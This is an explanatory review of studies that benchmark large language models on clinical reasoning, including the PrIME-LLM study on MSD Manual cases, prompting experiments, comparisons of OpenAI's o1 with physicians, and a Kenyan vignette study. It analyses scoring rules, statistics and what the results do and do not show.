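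In the main text, Rao and colleagues give no figures for testing, management or the miscellaneous questions. They say only that failure rates in these domains fell between those in the other two and varied between models. A supplementary table lists the rates for each model in each domain.

### Questions with images

Eighteen of the models could read images such as chest X-rays, CT scans and ECGs. Seven of them were significantly more accurate on questions with images than on text-only questions.

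| Model | Advantage on image questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 10 points |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 9 points |
| GPT-o3-Mini | 8 points |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 points |
| Grok 4 | 7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 points |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 6 points |

The other 11 showed no significant difference. Rao and colleagues describe GPT-4.5's advantage as "nearly a 5-point increase", but they report 10 points in the same sentence. Five points is the lower end of the confidence interval, so they may have copied the wrong number.

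Images significantly improved accuracy in seven of 18 models, and the paper calls the gains "limited and inconsistent". Mass General Brigham, however, said that most of the models became more accurate when they had laboratory results and imaging as well as text, and HealthDay reported that images improved most models. These claims could be true if they count differences too small to be significant.

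It is also doubtful that the images helped, because the researchers compared different questions rather than the same question with and without its picture. A question about what an ECG shows may have only one right answer, which makes it easier than a question with five. To measure an image's effect, they would have to replace it with a written description in some runs and compare the results.

Some of the seven results may also be due to chance. With 18 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would be significant even if images made no difference, and the main text mentions no correction for this. After a standard correction, only the results for GPT-4.5, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4 would remain significant.

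### Patients' age and sex

Failure rates were highest for young adult and middle-aged patients, particularly in differential diagnosis and management. They were lower for children, except in differential diagnosis. However, age had no significant effect in the regression.

Both results can be true, because the regression used accuracy rather than the failure rate. Longer lists of options in the questions about adults would raise the failure rate without making the models less accurate per option. The regression may also have missed the pattern. If the researchers entered age as a single number, they were testing for a steady rise or fall with age and would not have detected a peak in the middle.

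The age pattern could also come from a few difficult cases. If 29 patients fall into four age groups, each group has about seven, so two hard cases among the middle-aged would be enough to raise that group's rate.

The researchers found no consistent difference between male and female patients, as in 2023. This is weak evidence that the models treat them equally, because the men and women in the vignettes have different diseases. A direct test would change only the patient's sex in a case where it shouldn't affect the answer. Rao and colleagues also pointed out in 2023 that the manual's patients have classic symptoms, and that unusual presentations might reveal biases these cases do not.

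### A study in which diagnostic testing was weakest

Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, also used cases from the *MSD Manual*, but the models they tested did worst at choosing tests, not at differential diagnosis. They ran 36 cases on GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

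The researchers divided each case into up to five tasks: differential diagnosis (36 cases), essential immediate steps (10), relevant tests (21), final diagnosis (33) and treatment (31). They left out questions with images and ran every other question three times. Each time, the models were given the answer options and the correct answers to all earlier tasks, so a model that got the differential diagnosis wrong still had the right list when choosing tests.

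For tasks with several right answers, the score was recall, the share of the correct options that the model selected, so extra wrong choices did not lower the score. Final diagnosis had a single right answer, so each response was either right or wrong.

All three models were nearly perfect at final diagnosis and worst at choosing tests, with the other tasks in between. Gemini 2.5 Flash did at least as well as the other two on every task. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model's answers less random, made no significant difference.

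#### What structured prompting changed

Chai and Zomorrodi then tried MedPrompt, a method that had improved results on medical exams. It has three parts:

- The prompt includes three solved cases, each with step-by-step reasoning that the model wrote itself.
- The researchers choose solved cases that resemble the new one. In a second version, they chose them at random.
- The model answers three times with the options in a different order, and the software combines the answers.

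The researchers set aside about 30% of the cases for each task as examples, preferring cases the model had already answered correctly. When there were too few of these, they gave the model the correct answer and asked it to write the reasoning. They compared results with and without MedPrompt on the remaining cases, which were probably harder than average.

When given similar cases as examples, GPT-4o improved its score for choosing tests from 30.8% to 50.7%. Llama gained 17.9 points and Gemini gained 13.5. But GPT-4o's score for differential diagnosis fell from 71.1% to 56.0%. With both versions of this method, Gemini also got worse at differential diagnosis and Llama got worse at treatment.

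Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that a long prompt full of examples may distract a model from the current case, though they say their study can't confirm this. The way the software combined the three answers might also have lowered recall. If it kept only the options that appeared in most of them, it would have dropped conditions that the model selected only once. Few of the comparisons were statistically significant, and only about 15 testing cases remained after the examples were removed, so the exact size of these changes is uncertain.

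#### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested GPT-4o, which makes their conflicting results easier to compare. Chai and Zomorrodi scored it 40 points lower on choosing tests than on differential diagnosis, while the average model in the Mass General Brigham study scored 8 points higher on choosing tests.

The correct earlier answers can't explain this, because knowing the right list of conditions should have made it easier to choose tests. Removing easier cases can't explain it either. Even if GPT-4o had earned full marks on every case used as an example, its overall score for choosing tests would have been only about 52%, and choosing tests was already the weakest task before the researchers set any cases aside.

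The scoring rule is a more likely reason. The next table uses two invented questions, the earlier one about a woman who is short of breath and a second that asks which of 12 tests she needs.

| | Differential diagnosis | Diagnostic testing |
|---|---|---|
| Options listed | 8 | 12 |
| Options in the answer key | 5 | 3 |
| Model's selections | 4 right, 1 wrong | 1 right, 0 wrong |
| Share of correct options found | 80% | 33% |
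| Share of decisions that were right | 75% | 83% |

The answers are the same in both rows, but the scoring method changes which stage is weaker. Testing is much the weaker stage when scored by the share of correct options found, the measure Chai and Zomorrodi used. It is the stronger stage if every option counts as a decision, as in the 2023 study and probably the 2026 one, because the model gets credit for the nine tests it correctly left out.

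The choice of questions may also matter. Chai and Zomorrodi treated immediate steps as a separate task and excluded images. Rao and colleagues used a single testing domain, which may have included immediate steps and questions about reading an ECG. If those questions were easier, they would have raised the average.

Models scored highest on final diagnosis in both studies, and among the patient-related questions in 2023, so that result does not depend much on the scoring method. The scoring method does affect which of the two early stages, differential diagnosis or choosing tests, ranks lower. A hospital would be wrong to assume that a model is safe for choosing tests because it did worse on differential diagnosis. If GPT-4o finds fewer than half of the recommended tests, some patients would go without a test they need.

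### Whether the models settle on one answer too early

Rao and colleagues say the models were weak at differential diagnosis because they "collapse prematurely" onto single answers, whereas doctors keep several possibilities open and refine the list as they learn more. Doctors make this mistake too, and call it premature closure.

The explanation doesn't fit GPT-4o if taken literally. If GPT-4o had selected only one condition per question, it could have found at most half of the correct conditions when there were two, and a fifth when there were five. In Chai and Zomorrodi's study it found 71% on average, on cases that were probably harder than usual. A milder version of the explanation could still be right, since GPT-4o missed the other 29%, and 44% with MedPrompt.

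Succi's warnings to Medical Economics about a delayed stroke patient and to Hall about 20 extra tests suggest that the models list too many conditions, which is the opposite of premature closure. In 2023, ChatGPT sometimes refused to give any diagnosis, which is not premature closure either. A model can leave out the right conditions and add wrong ones in the same answer, but that is more poor selection than a rush to a conclusion.

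The published results can't settle the question, because the failure rate treats missed and extra conditions alike, and accuracy probably does too. The researchers would need to count them separately:

| Pattern in the models' lists | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Many conditions missed, few added | The models settle too early |
| Few missed, many added | The models are reluctant to rule anything out |
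| Many missed and many added | The models misjudge which conditions fit |
| The same few conditions missed or added by nearly every model | The answer key may be debatable |

They could probably do this without running new tests, because the students had already matched each reply to the manual's options. Chai and Zomorrodi calculated both recall and precision (the share of a model's choices that were correct) and put the precision figures in a supplement.

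Even these counts would describe only the first list. Premature closure also includes failing to reconsider a diagnosis when new information should change it, and most of the manual's cases seem to require a differential diagnosis only once. Script concordance testing is better suited to measuring this. PCMedProject's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* describes a set of 750 script concordance questions, in which a model is given a case and then one more piece of information, and judges how it changes the likelihood of a diagnosis or the value of a treatment. A model that had settled on a diagnosis too early would hardly lower its estimate of the likelihood after a finding that counted against that diagnosis.

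The wording of the question could also affect how many conditions a model lists. *MSD Manual* questions don't say how many options are correct. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Differential-Diagnosis Lists Generated by Generative Pretrained Transformer 3 Chatbot*, an early study, researchers asked a GPT-3 chatbot for lists of ten diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was on the list more than 90% of the time, but ranked first only a little more than half the time. So even an old model could name plausible alternatives to its first choice. This doesn't prove that it knew which ones to rule out, since a list of ten leaves room for many wrong guesses.

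Peter Attia MD goes further than Rao and colleagues, suggesting that strong results in final diagnosis may come from the same habit of naming one answer. That is possible, because a final diagnosis question rewards the habit. But the models also had test results by then, which would help almost anyone. Giving them the test results and asking again for every condition that remained possible would show whether the habit or the lack of information caused their earlier errors.

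### How much has changed since 2023

The accuracy figures suggest that differential diagnosis had improved a good deal in three years, although Succi told Medical Economics that it had not. This table compares ChatGPT's 2023 results with the estimated averages for the 21 models.

| Stage | ChatGPT, 2023 | 21 models, estimated | Fall in credit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential diagnosis | 60% | 75% | 37% |
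| Diagnostic testing | 70% | 83% | 43% |
| Final diagnosis | 77% | 96% | 83% |
| Management | 68% | 88% | 63% |

Differential diagnosis improved by about 15 points, slightly more than diagnostic testing did. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different numbers of cases and may have given partial credit differently. The average probably understates what the best models can do because it includes several from 2024 that were already out of date.

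Succi's claim about the gap between stages is better supported. The models improved in every category, but differential diagnosis did not catch up. In 2023, ChatGPT was 15.8 points less accurate in differential diagnosis than on the miscellaneous questions, and in 2026 the difference was still 16 points. The gap between differential and final diagnosis grew from about 17 points to 21.

The failure rate of over 80% is a poor measure of progress because it changes little while a model still makes several mistakes per question. For example, if a question has eight options and mistakes are independent, raising accuracy per option from 60% to 75% lowers the failure rate only from 98% to 90%. The 2023 paper also gives no failure rate to compare with the 2026 figure.

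### Whether the architecture sets a limit

When Healthcare Innovation asked whether the models could improve at this stage, Succi said he believed the weakness was an inherent limit of their architecture. He argued that language models predict patterns and need as much information as possible to do so. Little information is available about a patient who has just arrived. He compared the problem to hallucinations, false statements that models present as fact, which developers can reduce but, in his view, never eliminate.

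All 21 models, from five developers, were weak at differential diagnosis. Rao and colleagues found that the models trained to reason did modestly better overall but still had this weakness.

A weakness that every model shares could come from their common architecture, but it could also come from the questions, the answer key or the strict scoring rule, which were the same for all of them. The study included no other kind of AI system and no doctors, so it is impossible to tell how much of the failure rate comes from the models and how much from the test.

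A similar model can score much better under a different scoring rule. According to epocrates, OpenAI's o1 included the correct diagnosis in its list in 78.3% of 143 difficult published cases. GPT-o1 was also among the 21 models that failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions. Published cases usually give more information than a first visit does, so this doesn't refute Succi, but it shows that we can learn little about what a model can do from its failure rate alone.

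The argument about missing information also has a weakness, because having little information should make the correct list of diagnoses longer but not necessarily harder to produce. To answer a differential diagnosis question, a reader only has to list the conditions that the known facts leave open, and the manual's experts thought the history and examination were enough for that.

Succi also said that the models are not very good at getting the information they need. The study didn't test that, because the models received all the information from a fixed script.

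Chai and Zomorrodi raised GPT-4o's score for choosing tests by 20 points by changing only the prompt, so a low score at an early stage does not necessarily mean that a model has reached its limit. The same method made differential diagnosis worse, and nobody has shown that a better prompt would fix it. But models that still work by predicting text have gained 15 points since 2023, which suggests that the level ChatGPT had reached then was not a fixed limit.

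Any limit may be higher than today's scores. Succi told Healthcare Innovation that the technology "may get there in five to 20 years", though he expected its use at scale to take decades. Researchers could check whether progress is levelling off by plotting accuracy in differential diagnosis against each model's release date. Rao and colleagues plotted the PrIME-LLM score this way, but that score can keep rising even if differential diagnosis has stalled.

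## How the findings compare with tests against doctors and with other benchmarks

Rao and colleagues gave the 258 questions to the 21 models but not to any doctors. They acknowledge this as a limitation and say that the study was "not designed to answer human comparison questions" and that PrIME-LLM is not meant to show whether models are equal or inferior to clinicians.

The study's discussion section contrasts the models' early narrowing to one answer with the way doctors reason. The study has no data on physicians, so this comparison is based on a general view of how doctors work.

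### Why the failure rate needs a human figure

The models' failure rate of more than 80% doesn't show how much worse they are than doctors, because neither the 2023 paper nor the 2026 paper includes human results on the *MSD Manual* cases. A doctor would also have to match the manual's list exactly. By the same calculation as for the models, a doctor who judged 85% of options correctly would fail 73% of eight-option questions, and one who judged 95% correctly would fail 34%. The models could therefore be slightly worse than doctors or far worse.

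Doctors can do badly on published cases. According to Space Daily's *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5%* (2026), 21 experienced physicians averaged 20% on 304 difficult cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Microsoft's system, which simulates a panel of clinical experts, solved up to 85.5%. In October, Revell (2026) reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*.

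The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists a similar result from McDuff and colleagues. They gave 20 internal medicine physicians cases from the same journal. The physicians' top ten diagnoses included the right one 44.4% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a Google model trained for the task.

These cases are puzzles that the journal chose partly for their difficulty, and the researchers only checked for one correct diagnosis. The results show that a model with a high failure rate isn't necessarily worse than a doctor, but they can't replace testing doctors on the *MSD Manual* questions. That test would not take much work. If 20 doctors each answered the differential diagnosis questions, perhaps 30 in all, the students would have about 600 more answers to mark, compared with the 16,254 they had already marked for the models.

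### OpenAI's o1 against doctors

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues did compare a model with doctors in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* on 30 April 2026, 17 days after the Mass General Brigham study. They ran six experiments, five with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1, and one with o1. In the first five, the doctors' results came from earlier studies that had used the same cases.

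| Task | Cases | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| List possible diagnoses for difficult published cases | 143 | Right diagnosis on the list in 78.3% | Lower, on a subset of 101 cases |
| Write up the reasoning at four stages of a case | 20 | Perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups | 28 of 80 for attending physicians, 16 of 72 for residents |
| Plan a patient's management | 5 | Median score 89% | Median score 34% |
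| Reason through unpublished cases | 6 | Median score 97% | Median score 74% |
| Estimate the probability of a disease before and after a test | 5 | Similar to GPT-4 | Estimates varied much more |
| Give a second opinion on emergency patients at triage | 76 | Right or nearly right in 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |

Attending physicians are fully qualified, and residents are still training in their specialty. The scores for management and for the unpublished cases come from doctors who used conventional resources, without GPT-4.

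Brodeur and colleagues write in their abstract that the model outperformed the doctors in all the experiments. However, not every difference was statistically significant. On the unpublished cases, the model's estimated lead of 20 points could have been due to chance (P = 0.055), partly because there were only six cases.

They also counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions that a doctor should consider from the start. In the typical case, o1-preview listed 92% of them, which was not significantly more than the doctors or GPT-4 listed. The failure rates published in the Mass General Brigham study don't show how often a model missed one of these diagnoses.

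#### Real patients in an emergency department

The sixth experiment used the records of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, describes the method in more detail. The researchers randomly chose 80 patients from a two-week period, all admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The final analysis covers 76 of them.

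The researchers took the information available at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), after an emergency doctor had examined them, and on admission. GPT-4o, o1 and two internal medicine physicians each read the records and listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers kept at most five from each list.

Two other physicians then rated the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. A 5 meant that the list contained the exact diagnosis, and the researchers counted a 4 or 5 as a success. The researchers also rewrote the lists in a common format to hide their origin. This seems to have worked, because one rater said they couldn't tell the origin of 83.6% of the lists, and the other said the same of 94.4%.

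| Point in the visit | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 51 of 76 (67.1%) | 42 (55.3%) | 38 (50.0%) |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 55 (72.4%) | 47 (61.8%) | 40 (52.6%) |
| Admission | 62 (81.6%) | 60 (78.9%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The o1 model did better than the physicians at both early points, triage and after the examination, where there were significant differences, and the gap had narrowed by admission. Brodeur and colleagues report that o1's lead was widest at triage, when the least information was available, but this is true only of its lead over Physician 1, which was nine patients at triage and eight after the examination. Its lead over Physician 2 grew from 13 patients to 15. These patient counts are calculated from the published percentages.

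The records given to o1 contained more than the patient's symptoms. The triage record included a presumptive diagnosis from the staff, and the later records included the treating doctors' reasoning. The two physicians had the same records, so the comparison was fair. However, they were at a disadvantage compared with ordinary practice because they could not see or question the patient.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out that the task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions about a patient in real time. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield criticised the study for not analysing which patients the model got wrong. If its errors were concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms, a good average would be less reassuring.

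The earlier version of the paper described the model's performance as "superhuman". Brodeur and colleagues dropped the word from the title in *Science*, which was sensible because the emergency experiment had only two physicians.

### How both results can be true

GPT-o1 and GPT-4o were in both studies, so a difference in models can't explain why differential diagnosis was so weak in one and strong in the other.

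The two studies marked answers differently, which explains much of the contrast. In the emergency experiment, a list of five diagnoses succeeded if one was right or nearly right, even if the list left out other plausible conditions or included implausible ones. In the Mass General Brigham study, either mistake made the whole answer a failure.

In the invented case of the woman who is short of breath, the model's list included pneumonia but not a blood clot in the lung. If she had pneumonia, the list would pass under the emergency study's rule and fail under the strict one. If she had the blood clot, it would fail under both.

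The same ability can therefore produce very different scores. If a model judged each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, it would include the patient's actual condition in 80% of cases but get the whole list right in 17%. The first figure is close to o1's results in the emergency department, and the second fits a failure rate above 80%.

The lenient rule better measures whether a doctor who reads the list will see the right diagnosis, while the strict rule also checks the alternatives.

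The emergency results also raise doubts about how Rao and colleagues interpret the gap between early and late diagnosis. Between triage and admission, o1's success rate rose by 14 points, and the physicians' rates rose by 24 and 20. The doctors started lower and had more room to improve, but they clearly found the early stage harder too. The 21-point gap between differential and final diagnosis in the Mass General Brigham study therefore does not by itself show that models reason differently from doctors.

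### Choosing tests, and working with a doctor

Doctors also miss tests. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists a study by Ferber and colleagues, who built a simulated emergency department from hospital records and compared ten physicians with AI agents based on GPT-4o and o1-preview on 311 cases. The physicians requested 38.3% of the relevant procedures, and the AI requested 53.5%. The AI's diagnoses were also more accurate, at 87.8% compared with 78.1% for the physicians.

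Although the cases and answer keys differ, this suggests that GPT-4o is not necessarily worse than a doctor at choosing tests, even though it found fewer than half of the recommended ones in Chai and Zomorrodi's study. It may still be too unreliable to use alone.

Rao and colleagues recommend that clinicians supervise the models, but supervision doesn't guarantee that the pair will do better than either alone. The same supplement lists two randomised trials by Goh and colleagues that tested this with GPT-4:

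| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six vignettes | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management, five vignettes | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |

In diagnosis, the doctors gained little from using a model that scored much higher than they did. They may have ignored good suggestions or not known how to ask for them. In the management experiment, doctors' scores rose almost to the model's. Xing suggested to the Science Media Centre that these doctors may have deferred to the model, which would be a problem when it was wrong.

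### Clinicians and models in Kenya

Most of the comparisons so far used American cases. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on cases written by nurses in three Kenyan counties. The models were GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, MedGemma (a Google model for medicine) and DeepSeek R1, which was also in the Mass General Brigham study.

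In each vignette, a nurse described a patient and asked for advice. Fifty-one clinicians answered by hand in a workshop, usually taking 10 to 15 minutes per vignette, and the models answered the same questions. The researchers then drew a sample of 507 vignettes. Six Kenyan family physicians, working in pairs, rated the answers without knowing their source, scoring 11 qualities from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent). If the two ratings differed by one point, the lower one counted.

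| Quality | Clinicians' average | Range of the models' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25 to 4.72 |
| Leaves out little critical information | 2.58 | 4.16 to 4.68 |
| Adds little unnecessary information | 4.28 | 4.25 to 4.35 |
| Unlikely to cause harm | 3.68 | 4.54 to 4.81 |
| Any harm would be limited | 3.16 | 4.29 to 4.68 |

The clinicians did worst at including critical information, where the models had one of their largest leads. The models added no more unnecessary information than the clinicians did, so they did not get their high ratings just by listing everything. However, the ratings cover the whole answer and do not show how good the list of possible diagnoses was.

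The clinicians were not an especially strong comparison group. All are described as medical graduates in the methods section, but as nurses and clinical officers in the introduction. Of the 51, 27 had less than a year's experience. Mwaniki and colleagues consider this realistic because early-career doctors often advise nurses in Kenyan primary care. The comparison could have turned out differently with experienced family physicians, like those who did the rating.

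The models and clinicians also received different instructions. The researchers prompted each model to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines where appropriate. The clinicians had general guidance on what to include but did not see the rating criteria. The clinicians' handwritten notes, even when typed up, may also have been easy to tell apart from the models' polished prose. However, the researchers removed 231 incomplete or poor clinician answers before drawing the sample, which probably raised the clinicians' average.

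Mwaniki and colleagues plotted the 11 ratings on a radar chart, as Rao and colleagues did with their five domains, but did not calculate a score from the chart's area. They compared the models and clinicians on each quality separately, which shows that the models' lead was large for omissions and almost zero for unnecessary information.

### What happens when the questions change

Rao and colleagues gave every model the manual's exact wording in all three runs. The small variation between runs therefore doesn't show whether a model would give the same answer if someone described the patient differently.

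Gu (2025) describes six stress tests that look for this kind of weakness. The researchers removed or degraded parts of a question, changed its format, added distractions, and checked whether a model's stated reasoning supported its answer. They also recorded whether a model declined to answer when it lacked the information it needed.

Patient Safety Learning's *The illusion of readiness* (2025) describes how six leading models performed on six widely used medical benchmarks. The models often answered correctly without the image that a question depended on, changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt, and gave convincing but flawed reasoning.

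Seven models in the Mass General Brigham study did better on image questions than on text-only questions. These higher scores don't prove that the models read the images correctly, because a model may be able to guess what an ECG shows from the patient's history and the answer options.

A 2026 study tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched that January. The abstract, in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, describes 60 vignettes written by clinicians, each presented under 16 conditions, which produced 960 responses. In 52% of the emergencies, the service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. These cases included some of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

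This doesn't necessarily contradict o1's strong results at triage, because the tasks were different. In the Boston experiment, o1 named possible diagnoses, while ChatGPT Health had to say how urgently a patient needed care. A system could identify the right condition and still underestimate the danger. Brodeur and colleagues note that emergency decisions often concern urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go next, rather than an accurate diagnosis.

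### Benchmarks that measure other things

Rao and colleagues appear to be wrong that language models write the marking criteria for OpenAI's HealthBench. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes the criteria as physician-written, and Mwaniki and colleagues also say physicians wrote them. HealthBench has 48,562 criteria for what a good answer should contain, across 5,000 conversations.

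NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues in the same supplement, gives dangerous mistakes more weight than trivial ones, which PrIME-LLM doesn't do. It uses 100 real cases in which primary care doctors consulted specialists. The weighting is based on specialists' ratings of 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. The benchmark also separates harmful advice from harmful omissions.

Wu and colleagues tested 31 models and found a potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Safety was only moderately correlated with results on existing AI and medical knowledge tests. Those tests may not have included PrIME-LLM, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model with a high PrIME-LLM score is safe.

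### A plan to grade the reasoning itself

PrIME-LLM is based on the options a model chose, not on its reasons for choosing them. Adnan Agha and three colleagues in the United Arab Emirates want to grade the reasoning as well. Their protocol, *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, introduces a scale called REACT-AI, which divides reasoning into 13 parts.

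Each level of the scale has a behavioural anchor, a description of what an answer at that level looks like. The anchor for a low level might describe an answer that gives only one diagnosis, and the anchor for a high level might describe one that gives several and names the finding that would distinguish them. Raters match the answer to a description instead of relying on a general impression, which should make them more consistent.

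Agha and colleagues say PrIME-LLM and other recent measures make real progress beyond multiple-choice accuracy. But they argue that each research group has designed its own rubric for a single study, often with only a few levels and no behavioural anchors, so results are hard to compare across studies. As far as they can tell, nobody has adapted an anchored scale for AI clinical reasoning.

The protocol also fills some of the gaps in the Mass General Brigham study:

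- Five experts will answer the same five cases as the models, and researchers have already collected answers from 173 medical students.
- Two human raters will mark each of these answers without knowing its source.
- Six models will answer in a standard mode and a reasoning mode. For four of them, only the reasoning setting will change.

Over three runs, the models will produce 180 answers to the first five cases. AI judges will mark 3,600 answers to another 100 cases if their agreement with the human raters has a weighted kappa of at least 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That threshold may be hard to reach, because human educators reached only 0.56 with the scale's predecessor. No model will judge answers from its own developer's models.

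Five shared cases are very few for a comparison with doctors. The scale can also assess only the reasoning a model writes down, which may differ from how the model reached its answer. Agha and colleagues expect results in winter 2027.

### Outside opinions of PrIME-LLM

Susana Manso García was largely positive about the study in Science Media Centre Spain. She praised its systematic and transparent design, the number of models and the more than 16,000 responses. She called PrIME-LLM innovative because it covers several dimensions of clinical reasoning, and thought it could contribute to regulatory standards.

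Some of this praise is too generous. She considers the vignettes closer to practice than traditional multiple-choice tests, but most of the manual's questions are also multiple choice, with more than one right answer. She also says the study highlights the problem of hallucinations, which Rao and colleagues mention as a concern but do not report measuring.

Her main reservation about the score is that it is new and "has not been widely validated". She also notes that marking by medical students introduces some subjectivity.

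Peter Attia MD accepts the reasoning behind the score but treats the results as a baseline for models without tools. The commentary compares them with the findings of Brodeur and colleagues and concludes that the most important question, whether models improve doctors' decisions in practice, is still open. It calls for evidence from real clinical work before hospitals use models more widely, much as regulators require for drugs.

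To validate PrIME-LLM, researchers would have to show that models with higher scores also do better elsewhere, for example when experts rate their advice on new cases. The emergency experiment offers one small check. GPT-o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on PrIME-LLM and also did better overall on the Boston patients. But a plain average of accuracy would probably have predicted the same result, since it ranks most pairs of models in the same order as PrIME-LLM.
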